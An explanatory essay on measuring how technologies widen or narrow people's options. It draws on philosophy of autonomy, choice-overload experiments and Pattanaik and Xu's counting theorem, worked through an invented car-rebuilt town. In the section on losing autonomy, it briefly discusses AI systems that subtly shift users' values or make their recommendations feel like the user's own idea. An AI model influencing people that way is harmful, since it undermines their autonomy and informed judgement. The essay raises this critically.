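# Measuring How Technologies Widen or Narrow the Options Open to People

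## What does it mean for a technology to widen or narrow people's options?

People have argued for centuries about particular freedoms, such as the freedom to worship, publish or leave the country. The question of how much choice a person has overall, and whether it has grown or shrunk, is more recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* dates philosophers' work on it to the last three decades or so. Economists who study collective decisions have also worked on it, some of them because they wanted an alternative to judging societies by how satisfied their members are. The question is a practical one for technology because a road, a drug or a piece of software makes some things possible and others impractical, and these effects are rarely the same for everybody.

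### Options and option sets

An option is something a person could do or bring about if they chose to. A person or group's option set is all the options open to them at a given time. Economists usually call this an "opportunity set", which Bervoets defines similarly as all the options available to individuals, from which they will choose. The set can include almost anything. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy mention bundles of goods, political candidates and lawful activities. Whoever defines the set chooses what to include based on the question, so a study of commuting would list ways of getting to work and a study of careers would list occupations.

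Options on the same list may or may not exclude one another. Ryan's (2012) survey of the economic literature, *Freedom of Opportunity*, distinguishes sets of whole life courses, of which a person can live only one, from sets of freedoms that a person can use together. The difference matters when money is short. If someone can afford a car or the rent but not both, a list of their options still includes each. For this reason, some philosophers look at combinations of actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Carter treats legal penalties this way. In his view, a fine leaves people able to do the forbidden thing, but they can't both do it and spend the money on something else.

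In the definition, "could" means that a person has the means to do something as well as the right to do it. *The Capability Approach* (2011), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the school of thought founded by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote and whom nobody will stop, but who has no transport to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Sen's followers would say that she has a formal freedom but not a real one, because a real freedom requires all the means of using it. They use the term "conversion factors" for the circumstances that decide whether she can turn a right or a sum of money into an actual ability, such as her health, the local roads and local customs. In the sense used here, she has the option of voting only once she has a way to reach the polling station.

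Options can be open to different degrees. Accessibility is how easily and reliably a person can take an option, given its cost, their skills and other people's conduct. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) treats ease and reliability separately. Temptation, for instance, can make an option hard to take even when nothing outside the person prevents it. An option that a person can take today may also be unreliable, because someone else could withdraw it at will. Cote assesses reliability by how much about the world would have to change before the option disappeared.

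Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether the cause of a missing option matters. People cannot leave a house if a snowdrift blocks the front door or if a neighbour locks it, but many philosophers would call them unfree only if the neighbour locked it. Friedrich von Hayek, the economist and defender of free markets, went further and counted only obstacles that other people create on purpose, so impersonal economic forces could shrink a person's options without making them less free. Sen and others treat any inability as a loss of freedom. When technology removes an option, usually nobody intended it to, so a study of lost freedom that used Hayek's definition would miss most of these losses. Studying option sets avoids this dispute, since people can agree that an option is gone and still disagree about who, if anyone, wronged whom.

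An inventory of options would miss some of the damage that interference does. In *Autonomy and Options*, a philosophical essay on what range of choice is best for a person, Wall argues that unjustified interference by an employer or a spouse does more damage than an equal loss of options through natural events, because it also spoils a relationship that affects what the remaining options are like. Wall thinks this extra damage is very small when the interference comes from a stranger or a distant government.

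### Freedom of choice and autonomy

Freedom of choice is how much choice a set of options offers, regardless of which option the person takes. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. In one setting, engineering is the only occupation open to her; in another, she picks it from a broad array of plausible and attractive occupations. Foster holds that Jill has more freedom of choice in the second setting, provided that the added occupations have some value and the effort of deciding among them does not outweigh the benefit. Economists usually evaluate a choice by its outcome, which would make the two settings equally good.

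Autonomy is broader and means governing one's own life, which requires suitable options, the ability to choose among them, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Wall describes autonomous people as leading their lives "on their own terms", at least to a substantial extent. *Developing survey measures of inequality of autonomy in the UK* (2012) divides autonomy along similar lines into self-reflection, active or delegated decision-making, and a wide variety of high-quality options. The obstacles it lists are conditioned expectations, coercion, and structural constraints such as a lack of advice and support.

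Jill's case shows how autonomy differs from freedom of choice. Foster imagines her becoming a teacher after being pressured to follow a local chieftain's wishes, or after an official has made the choice for her. The same jobs exist as before, but she no longer controls which one she enters, even if she would have chosen teaching anyway. So a technology that manipulates people can reduce their autonomy without removing any of their options. Whether having more options makes people more autonomous is a separate question.

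### Extent, value and holder

The statement "This technology gives people more options" contains at least three claims. The first is about extent, meaning how much choice the option set offers. The second, which is usually implied, is about value, meaning how good it is to have that set. The third is about the holder of the options, since "people" could mean one person, a group, or a generation not yet born.

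The extent of a set of options is easily confused with its value. If one pharmacy starts stocking a fifth brand of the same painkiller and another starts stocking insulin, each has added one product, but the insulin matters more. Ryan asks whether a proposed ranking orders sets by extent or by value and, if by value, whether that value is instrumental (the set helps people get what they want) or intrinsic (having the choice is good in itself). *Freedom and Opportunity*, an article on attempts to include the value of alternatives in measures of freedom, traces the differences between those measures to rival moral standards for what makes an option good. It concludes that the meaning of freedom and the value of option sets need to be discussed separately.

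Not everyone accepts the separation. The philosopher Charles Taylor held that freedom matters because people have purposes, which suggests that a new option adds to freedom only to the extent that it opens up a purpose worth having. Cote sets out a reply that Will Kymlicka began and Carter developed. If an option counts only because it is valuable, its value is already a reason to provide it, and the notion of overall freedom adds nothing. That reply seems right, but only against measures that give more weight to better options. As Cote points out, a measure can give more weight to options that differ from one another without grading them, and it then remains a measure of extent.

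Better data will not settle disputes of this kind. Cote argues that people who disagree about how to measure freedom are really disagreeing about what freedom is. Economists who disagree about how to measure inflation, by contrast, at least agree that they are trying to measure the rise in prices. We can still learn from how the public uses the words. *Freedom counts* surveyed 4,902 people in 10 countries and asked them to compare option sets in terms of welfare and in terms of freedom of choice.

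People overlook even more easily who holds an option. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that every statement about freedom relates an agent, something that might prevent the agent, and something the agent might do or become. A statement that omits the agent is therefore incomplete. For example, an alcohol interlock stops a car from starting when the driver has been drinking. A driver who chooses to install one in the morning is using a new option to give up another, driving after drinking that evening. When a court orders the device, the court has the new option and the driver only loses one.

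A group's options can differ from the sum of its members' options. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen considered workers who are each free to leave the working class by starting a business. There is room for only a few to do so, so each can leave only if most of the others do not. Counting one exit per worker would overstate what the workers can do as a class. Later generations pose a different problem, because their options depend on what people now build and use up, and nobody can ask them what they would like to be able to do.

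The value of an option also depends on who holds it. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around family farming until market pressure drives family farms out of business. He may still have many other jobs to choose from, and younger neighbours might well prefer the new range of jobs to the old one. But he has lost the option that his past commitments made essential. Wall calls such options "vital", and concludes that judging whether a person's range of options is adequate requires knowing a good deal about that person's plans.

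### How technology changes an option set

The most obvious way a technology widens people's options is by adding new ones. Mechanical ventilators, for example, let doctors keep a body's circulation going after the brain had died for the first time, which made it possible to save more organs for transplant.

A technology can also physically remove an option. In *Tools for Conviviality*, a polemic against industrial society from the early 1970s, Illich writes that people, rice and tax collectors in Thailand had all travelled easily by canal until road builders filled in major canals. Economists said that buses and trucks moved more money through the economy, but according to Illich most Thais lost the independence that a family rice boat had given them.

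More often, a technology leaves an option in place but changes its price or the skill it requires. Translation software lets someone who reads only English make sense of a Portuguese lease. A car park that accepts payment only through a phone app is harder for a driver without a smartphone to use, even though the parking spaces are still there. These are changes in accessibility, which a simple list of options would not show.

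Technology also changes what others expect of people. Once nearly everyone carries a mobile phone, a person who cannot be reached for an afternoon has to explain why, though being out of touch used to be a normal result of leaving the house. *Autonomy and the Information Environment* argues similarly that a legal rule can remove options either by prohibiting them or by leading individuals and organisations to adjust in predictable ways that remove them in practice. Technology can prompt the same kind of adjustment, as when shops stop taking cash because most customers pay by card.

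These effects can work against one another, as Illich's figures on housing in Massachusetts suggest. In 1945 owners had built, or taken full responsibility for building, 32 percent of one-family homes there. By 1970 the share had fallen to 11 percent, even though tools and materials for self-building had improved. Illich blames the decline on unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. But the figures record only what people did, and some families may have bought a finished house because they preferred one. To show that the option itself had shrunk, Illich would need evidence about families who wanted to build and could not. The difference between what people do and what they could have done matters throughout this subject.

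To judge whether a technology has widened or narrowed people's options, an evaluator also needs a baseline to compare its effect with. Using the situation just before the technology arrived can mislead. If a railway was about to close anyway, an evaluator who used this baseline would wrongly attribute the loss of the railway to a new motorway. The evaluator could instead ask what options people would have had if nobody had built the motorway, or if the government had built a different one that was equally feasible. These three baselines can lead to different answers, and the last two require the evaluator to guess what would have happened.

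### A town rebuilt for cars

An invented town makes these ideas simple enough to calculate with. It has 100 adults, 70 of whom can drive. At first everyone can walk, cycle or take the tram, and drivers can also use a car. The town is then rebuilt for cars. Afterwards drivers can choose among petrol, diesel, hybrid and electric cars, and anyone can take a taxi, but nobody can get around by walking, cycling or tram any longer. Average income has risen. The baseline is the town just before the rebuilding.

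| Adults | Options before | Options after |
|---|---|---|
| 70 who can drive | walking, cycling, tram, car | petrol car, diesel car, hybrid car, electric car, taxi |
| 30 who cannot drive | walking, cycling, tram | taxi |

The table describes cars in more detail after the rebuilding than before it, and measures differ in how finely they describe options. The town is only slightly simpler than real cases. Illich wrote that cars had practically ruled out getting about on foot or by bicycle in Los Angeles. He called this a "radical monopoly", meaning that one type of product dominates a whole area of life, whichever brands compete within it. Illich cared that motor traffic curtailed the right to walk, and thought it irrelevant whether people drove more Chevrolets than Fords.

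Someone evaluating the town could look at welfare (how well people's lives go, or how far they get what they prefer), resources (the money, machines, skills and natural systems they hold) or options, and could reach a different conclusion with each. Sen's standard example against looking only at resources compares two people with equal means, one of whom uses a wheelchair. She must spend part of her money on the wheelchair and can go only where it can take her, so she has fewer options. Looking only at welfare can also mislead, because people who live in deprivation often lower their expectations and report more contentment than their circumstances would suggest. Welfare may also fail to reflect a difference in options, since Jill the engineer may be equally happy in her work whether or not she had any alternative to it. The rise in the town's average income is a fact about resources, and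 we can infer little from it about how satisfied the 100 adults are or which of them received the money.

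## Do more options make people more autonomous?

If Jill would be just as happy in engineering without any alternative, something other than her happiness must explain why the other jobs matter. People seldom know in advance what they will want, so having more kinds of work available improves their odds of finding one that suits them. But Jill already has the job she wants, so this gives her no reason to care about the rest. Wall thinks people need options to have control over their lives, and that someone with hardly any options lacks this control even if their life happens to be the kind they want to lead. Wall also describes a person who weighs up several possibilities, picks one, and later learns that the others were never available. The person would have made the same decision anyway, but Wall expects them to feel that their choice lacked something. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction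 matters will not share these judgements, and the examples don't prove that view wrong.

### Raz's three conditions

Many later writers start from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The mental abilities are those needed to form plans and carry them out.

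Raz explained the second condition with two invented people. A man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food to survive. He can decide whether to eat now or a little later, or whether to scratch his left ear, but nothing more important. A woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, and staying alive takes all her strength, ingenuity and attention. Both have sound minds and no other person is interfering with them, but according to Raz neither is autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only choices of life and death. An adequate range has to include everyday choices as well as choices that shape a life, and the options must differ from one another.

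The man in the pit is a problem for anyone measuring choice by counting options. If eating at noon and eating a minute later are separate options, he has hundreds of options a day.

Raz also proposed a general test of adequacy. People's options should let them, throughout their lives, "exercise all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise", or decline to develop any of them. These include drives to move about, stimulate the senses, use the imagination, feel affection and occupy the mind. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish, a religious community that keeps apart from modern society, would pass this test, though Wall doubts that its members have an adequate range of options. Adding drives to the list might fix this. Wall also objects that the test covers drives all humans share, while people need options that suit their own natures, and this objection is harder to answer.

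### Why the best range is not always the widest

Raz's condition is a threshold, so a person either has enough options or does not. Wall would rather ask which set of options is best for a person. Wall's example is Henry, who already has an adequate range but could be given a further option that would engage his interest. Wall argues that anyone who cares about Henry's autonomy has a reason to provide that option. The burden on other people may outweigh this reason, but under a threshold the reason would not exist.

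The best set of options need not be the biggest. Wall uses "robustness" for a combined score of the number and variety of options, and gives two reasons against simply maximising it. First, people sometimes govern their lives by closing off options, as when they marry. Second, some options are so enticing that they draw people away from their own plans. For example, a betting app on the phone of someone trying to stop gambling makes their option set more robust, even though it makes quitting harder.

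This standard requires a lot of information. A government could check whether everyone has a choice of occupation, but it could not work out the best set of options for each citizen over a lifetime. Wall accepts that people have to rely on rough judgements in practice. A threshold is therefore still useful for public policy, even if Wall is right that it leaves something out.

People's past commitments also matter, as Wall's example of the family farmer showed. Raz observed that the longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to replace it. Wall infers that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, because rapid change can take away options that people have built their lives around. When newspapers switched to computers, a compositor who had set metal type for thirty years lost his career in this way, even if a list of occupations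 showed only a gain.

Wall does not conclude that societies should stop changing, because people also need to be able to discover new ways of living. This need conflicts with the first need so sharply that perhaps no set of options would be adequate for every member of a modern society. The farmer's interest in keeping his farm also doesn't give him a claim on everyone else, since saving it might burden them too much. But Wall insists that a society which lets family farms fail for the sake of efficiency should admit that it is putting economic interests ahead of some members' autonomy. That seems right, but it leaves open how much change is too much, because Wall proposes no method for balancing the farmer's interest against other people's.

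### Carter and Dworkin on the value of an extra option

Raz and Wall both judge a set of options partly by which options it contains. Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), which also proposes a physical way of measuring freedom, argues that having more freedom is valuable whatever the particular options are, which Carter calls freedom's "non-specific value". One of his arguments is that nobody can tell which options will turn out to matter, so people have a reason to want options they cannot yet see a use for. Households similarly save money without knowing which repair it will pay for. Hayek had made a related argument, that whole societies progress partly through experiments whose results nobody could have predicted.

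Carter holds that even a bad option adds to a person's freedom. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, and that a person needs only morally acceptable options to be autonomous. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that these claims are too strong. Wall makes a similar case using the philosopher Bernard Williams's imagined version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks that Gauguin wronged his family by going, but that being able to go still served his autonomy. If so, a measure that excludes every immoral option leaves out some that can matter to autonomy.

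The argument from ignorance supports a presumption in favour of more options, but it does not show that every new option is a benefit. Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that an extra option can leave people worse off, contrary to the common view that anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. Choosing takes effort, because people have to find out about the alternatives and decide among them. It also brings responsibility. Before prenatal tests existed, parents could not have known that their child would be born with a genetic condition. Once the tests are available, other people can hold parents responsible for refusing one, or for what they did after the result. Relatives, doctors and insurers may also press them to choose in a particular way.

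In terms of option sets, Dworkin's point is that expanding {x} to {x, y} can change x itself. The usual reasoning, that the person can't be worse off because x is still there, depends on x staying the same. If x was "having a child without knowing", the option of finding out turns it into "having a child after refusing to find out". The parents can now go without knowing only by choosing to, and they may have to defend their choice.

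A follower of Carter could reply that the parents have lost the option of going untested without explaining themselves, and that a careful description of their options would show this loss. This is a good answer to the problem of social pressure, but it works less well for responsibility and the effort of deciding, which would remain even if nobody else commented.

Technologies that people come to expect of one another, such as the mobile phone, repeatedly create this problem. Suppose a hospital buys software that suggests diagnoses and lets its doctors decide whether to consult it. At first the doctors have an extra source of advice. After a few years most of them use it, and a doctor who makes a mistake without consulting it has to explain why. Krook (2025) predicts something similar on a far larger scale in *When Autonomy Breaks*: once AI makes better decisions than people do, institutions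 will favour its decisions and resist human ones. That forecast depends on AI outperforming people across much of life, whereas the pressure on the doctor requires only that her colleagues use the software and her employer knows it. Whether a society should ever close an option to spare people such pressure is a separate question.

### The choice-overload experiments

Dworkin's argument was philosophical, but psychologists have since tested whether having more options can make people worse off. In the best-known experiment, from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers at an upscale grocery store a tasting display of either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who stopped at it bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction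 with their pick at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. Psychologists call such effects "choice overload".

Other researchers often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments and expressed each result as an effect size, *d*, the difference between the small-set and large-set groups measured in standard deviations. A positive *d* means the larger set had worse results.

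| Comparison | Participants | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Original jam study, 6 or 24 jams | 249 | 0.77 |
| German repeat of the jam study, 6 or 24 jams | 504 | 0.02 |
| 4 or 16 chocolates, people with an ideal chocolate in mind | 45 | −0.36 |
| 4 or 16 chocolates, people without one | 43 | 0.72 |
| Average of all 63 comparisons | 5,036 | 0.02 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from −0.09 to 0.12, so the typical effect in these experiments was close to zero. The results also varied more than chance would easily explain. One possible reason, suggested by the two groups in the chocolate experiment, is that extra options help people who already know what they like and can hinder people who do not. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and did find a significant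 overall effect once they allowed for four circumstances: how hard the task is, how complex the options are, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain the conflict between these analyses by arguing that satisfaction first rises and then falls as the number of options grows, and that it peaks at different points for different people and tasks. An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 could therefore find a benefit, a harm or no difference, depending on where the peak lies.

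The standard test may also miss real overload. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that with more jams on the table, more shoppers should find one they like. If 12 percent buy from a set of 6, and each jam has the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, then about 40 percent should buy from a set of 24, since 1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40. A researcher who saw 12 percent buying from both sets would report no overload, even though the rate for the larger set was 28 percentage points lower than expected. Dean and colleagues devised stricter tests and detected overload in an experiment designed to produce it. Their result shows that older methods can overlook the effect, but it does not show how common the effect is.

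Outside the laboratory, people seem to complain more often of too little choice than of too much. *Choice deprivation choice overload and satisfaction choices across six nations* surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States about six kinds of choice. People in most of these countries usually reported having less choice than they wanted, and only those in the United States commonly reported having too much. Too little choice was also more strongly associated with dissatisfaction than too much.

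We can learn little about autonomy from this evidence. The experimenters mostly recorded whether people chose something and how much they liked it, but a shopper who walks away from 24 jams is as autonomous as one who buys a jar. Both groups also had several options, so the experiments compare one comfortable range with another and don't cover people in the position of the man in the pit. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* reports a comparison closer to his situation, from an experiment on mental-health exercises. People offered 4 or 16 exercises seemed more likely to practise one than people offered only a single exercise, and were more satisfied with their decision.

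Overload would matter more for autonomy if it led people to give up on important decisions. As a possible example, Scheibehenne and colleagues cite a finding that employees in the United States were less likely to join a company pension scheme when it offered more plans. This is only a correlation, but if large menus do cause people to accept the default, whoever sets the default gains influence over them.

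### Losing autonomy while keeping every option

People's preferences can change to fit the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed these "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a girl grows up in a town where no firm will hire a woman as an engineer, and she comes to think engineering is dull. A measure that counted only the options she wanted would show no loss. If the firms later open every job to women, she will have more options but may never consider the new ones.

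Not every adapted preference should be dismissed. Everyone's tastes depend partly on what was available when they were young, and a person who moves to the country may deliberately learn to enjoy it. So critics of adaptive preferences need to explain what makes some of them suspect. Dworkin's idea of "procedural independence" is one attempt. As *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) explains, it concerns how people come to identify a desire as their own. The girl's dislike of engineering would be suspect if she had never had a chance to examine it.

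Manipulation can deliberately interfere with that process. Wall imagines a person with excellent powers of reflection, but someone else controls the person's surroundings to steer how those powers are used. This person may have as many options as anyone, but is following another person's will. However, according to *Safeguarding Autonomy*, the philosopher Robert Noggle has identified cases in which manipulation may increase autonomy, and other writers deny that it takes away its victims' authority over themselves. A friend who tricks someone into staying away from a casino, for instance, might increase that person's autonomy. Such cases make it harder to say when manipulation is wrong, but they do not help anyone detect it by examining a person's options.

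AI systems that help people make decisions could reduce autonomy in this way even if nobody intends them to. In *Autonomy by design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine cases from medicine, finance and education. They focus on people's ability to govern their own actions within an area of skill, which depends on making informed judgements and forming values that are really their own. They argue that AI can weaken people's ability to make informed judgements when it gives no reliable sign of being wrong, and their ability to form their own values when it shifts those values without their noticing.

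A measure of options could detect some of this damage. If a doctor relies on diagnostic software until she can no longer diagnose without it, working alone has become less accessible to her, and a measure that accounts for skill would register the change. It would not register a shift in values. Suppose a cautious saver uses software that always ranks funds by expected return, and after a year she cares much less about risk. She can still buy all the same funds just as easily.

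The way conversational systems talk to users may have a similar effect. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for AI systems with humanlike qualities, argues that warmth, repetition and the order in which a system presents options can make its recommendation feel like the user's own idea. Users do not guard against this influence because it does not feel like pressure. The article concludes that a user's apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that telling users about the influence is not enough to protect them. Like Buijsman and colleagues' argument, this explains how people could lose autonomy but does not establish how often they do.

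Krook goes further, arguing that people would lose autonomy even to an AI that acted in their best interests, and that no benefit could compensate them. Krook supports this with the "happy slave", a figure that defenders of American slavery invoked, but also denies that the slave's happiness is real. If that is right, the slave has neither autonomy nor happiness, so the example cannot show that autonomy matters more. Wall's example of a contented person with no control is a better test. It suggests that autonomy has some value of its own, but not that this value outweighs everything else.

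### What a measure of options should track

A measure of options has to account for how much the options matter and how different they are to be useful for assessing autonomy. Otherwise, the man in the pit will score well. It also has to reflect how easily each person can take an option, including whether they still have the skill. An evaluator should apply the measure to individuals over several years, since a single count for a whole town would miss what happened to the compositor. The evaluator should also record the disadvantages of refusing a new option, because the doctor who prefers to work alone may have to justify herself once her colleagues use the software.

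Suppose two savers have the same money, knowledge and funds to choose from, but one has thought about risk and the other has absorbed the software's ranking. Even a measure with all these properties would give them the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out how each came to want what she wants, perhaps by showing both how the software ranks funds and asking whether they still agree with the ranking.

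## Can freedom of choice be measured by counting options?

The simplest measure of freedom of choice is the number of options a person has. This measure ignores whether the options matter, and Raz's man in the pit has hundreds a day but none that do. Counting is still hard to replace, because Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions about freedom has to use the cardinality rule. Under this rule, one option set offers more freedom of choice than another if and only if it has more members.

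### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

The theorem is about one person who might face any of various finite option sets and will take one option from the set they get. Write A ≽ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B", A ≻ B for "A offers more" and A ~ B for a tie. The ranking has to be transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Pattanaik and Xu add three axioms, or conditions that the ranking must meet:

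- No choice: {x} ~ {y}. All one-option sets tie. Someone who can only walk has no choice, and neither does someone who can only take the tram.
- Extra option: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A with x added ≽ B with x added. Giving both sets the same new option, or taking away one they share, leaves their order unchanged.

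Counting meets all three conditions. The proof that no other ranking does starts with sets of equal size, such as {car, tram} and {walking, cycling}. The no-choice axiom gives {tram} ~ {cycling}, and adding the car to both gives {car, tram} ~ {car, cycling}. The same axiom gives {car} ~ {walking}, and adding cycling to both gives {car, cycling} ~ {walking, cycling}. By transitivity, {car, tram} ~ {walking, cycling}.

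The same method works for sets of any size, by induction. Suppose all sets of n options tie, and let A and B each have n + 1 options. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of n options, which tie, so by independence A and B tie too. If A and B share nothing, replacing one member of B with a member of A gives a set B′ that shares an option with A and at least one with B. B′ therefore ties with both, so A and B tie.

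Next, suppose A has more options than B. Some subset F of A is the same size as B, so F ~ B. For any option f in F and any option g in A but not in F, the extra-option axiom gives {f, g} ≻ {f}. Adding the rest of F to both sides, one option at a time, gives F with g added ≻ F. Repeating this for every option in A that is not in F gives A ≻ F, and therefore A ≻ B.

Pattanaik and Xu need only two axioms about sets of one or two options, together with independence and transitivity, to rank every pair of sets. They do not assume that every pair is comparable.

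### Why Pattanaik and Xu distrusted their result

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility theorem. Such a theorem normally proves that no rule can satisfy every axiom on a plausible list. Counting satisfies all of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, but they thought it so crude that at least one of the axioms had to be dropped.

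They suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. If one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car, the no-choice axiom implies that they have equal freedom. If both can then also travel by red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, although the first can choose between a train and a car and the second only between two colours of car.

Foster traces the problem to the no-choice axiom instead, after weakening the other two. If an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, only one other ranking becomes possible, the useless one in which all sets tie. Foster then also weakens independence, so that adding the same option to two sets cannot reverse their order but removing a shared option may change it. This allows rankings that count up to some number k and ignore any further options. For example, with k = 3, a person with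 three options has as much freedom as a person with thirty. This rule is a little like Raz's threshold, except that Raz also wanted the options to differ in kind. Even with both axioms weakened, every permitted ranking is still some form of counting.

The objection that counting ignores how similar options are is a reason to doubt independence, as the red car example shows. The objection that counting ignores how good options are is instead a reason to doubt the no-choice axiom, which treats having only the best option as equal to having only the worst.

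### Counting in the rebuilt town

In the town rebuilt for cars, the 70 drivers go from four options to five (four types of car and a taxi), and the 30 non-drivers go from three to one. The average number of options per person rises from (70 × 4 + 30 × 3) / 100 = 3.7 to (70 × 5 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 3.8. By this measure the town has slightly more freedom of choice, even though nobody can walk to work any more.

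The theorem ranks one person's possible option sets. It does not justify taking that average, because it does not show that a fifth option adds as much freedom as a second, or that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. If we count at most three options per person, the drivers stay at 3, the non-drivers fall from 3 to 1, and the average falls from 3.0 to 2.4. An average also doesn't show who has the options. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes Kranich's measure of inequality between two people, which is the difference between their option counts. By that measure, the gap between a driver and a non-driver grows from 1 to 4.

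All these figures depend on treating the four types of car as four options. Philosophers call this the problem of individuation, which means deciding what counts as one thing and what counts as two. If the four types count as one option, drivers have two options after the rebuilding, car and taxi. The rebuilding then lowers the average from 3.7 to 1.7 and leaves the gap between drivers and non-drivers at 1.

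| How cars are described | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| One option before, four after | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| One option before and after | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Four options before and after | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Describing cars the same way before and after the rebuilding does not always settle the count. If drivers could already buy all four types, either description shows everyone losing two options, because each resident loses walking, cycling and the tram and gains only the taxi. But if only petrol cars existed before the rebuilding, the other three types are new. The finer description then shows drivers going from four options to five, while the coarser one shows them going from four to two, and both are consistent. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether a hybrid differs enough from a petrol car to count separately.

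Steiner's counting method has the same difficulty. As Barberà and colleagues explain, Steiner starts from a fixed list of actions and measures freedom as the share of them that a person is free to take. A driver's freedom rises from 4/8 to 5/8 if the list includes all eight ways of getting around, but falls from 4/5 to 2/5 if cars are a single entry, which shortens the list to five.

Options that vary continuously cannot be counted. A commuter who can leave home at any moment between seven and nine has infinitely many departure times, but so does one who can leave only between seven and eight. Pattanaik and Xu later explored ranking such sets of options by volume. Here, volume would be the length of the period, so the first commuter would have more freedom than the second.

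The underlying problem with counting is that it treats every pair of options as equally different. Van Hees proved this by rewriting the independence condition so that a new option's effect depends on how much it differs from the options already in the set. The cardinality rule meets this revised condition only if every pair of options is equally different. Diversity measures drop that assumption but require someone to judge how different the options are.

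### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are. He imagined wanting to take a short walk home from the office. In one case he may only walk, and in the other he may only hop home on one leg. The no-choice axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which Sen thought absurd because anyone would choose to walk. The extra-option axiom has a similar problem, because it treats permission to hop as a gain in freedom for someone who can already walk. In another of Sen's examples, three options that are great, terrific and wonderful count the same as three that are bad, awful and dismal.

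A defender of counting can reply that preferences affect the value of freedom but not its extent, which is also van Hees's view. On this view, neither walk home involves any choice, though one is much nicer. This reply is consistent with the no-choice axiom, but if the count measures only extent, a town council cannot use it to decide which option set would be better for residents.

Foster thinks the no-choice axiom makes sense when nobody knows anything about the options except that they are distinct. Once we know what the person prefers, defenders of counting need to explain why a measure of freedom should ignore it. Economists who agree with Sen have proposed several measures that use preferences.

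### Measures that use preferences

The measure most familiar to economists is indirect utility, which values a set of options at the largest u(x) in it, where u(x) is how much the person likes option x. By this measure, a driver in the town who would always have taken the car has lost nothing, but a driver who loved cycling has lost a lot. Ryan presents David Kreps's 1979 theorem that a ranking of sets has this form if and only if every pair of sets is comparable, the ranking is transitive, and adding all of set B's options to set A makes no difference whenever A is already at least as good as B.

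Indirect utility reflects the quality of Jill's options, but the careers she turns down add nothing to it. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu therefore combined it with counting. Suppose a resident prefers cycling to the tram and the tram to a taxi. A rule that compares the best options first, and counts only to break ties, ranks {cycling} above {tram, taxi}, while a rule that counts first ranks {tram, taxi} higher. A third rule ranks two sets only if both criteria agree, so it leaves these two unranked. Foster objects that such combinations are arbitrary without an explanation of why options a person will never take should matter.

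Kreps's work also suggests an answer, which is that people often have to choose between option sets before they know what they will want. Kenneth Arrow turned this idea into a formula. Each possible future taste has a probability and its own scale of utility, and a set is worth the average utility of its best option, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a resident has a 50 percent chance of developing a bad knee:

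| | Healthy knee | Bad knee |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 10 | 0 |
| Tram | 6 | 8 |
| Car | 5 | 7 |

Cycling alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the tram alone is worth 7. Together they are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, since the resident can cycle if healthy and take the tram otherwise. Adding the car leaves the value at 9, because the car is never the best option. So under this measure, an option can add value even if the resident ends up not using it, but not every added option does.

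Barberà and colleagues describe how to infer possible tastes from choices between sets of options. Using Kreps's theorem, Nehring and Puppe showed that a ranking of sets always fits some collection of possible tastes if extra options never reduce freedom and any option that improves a large set also improves every smaller set within it. More than one collection may fit, so even someone who knew the whole ranking could not be sure which tastes a person had in mind.

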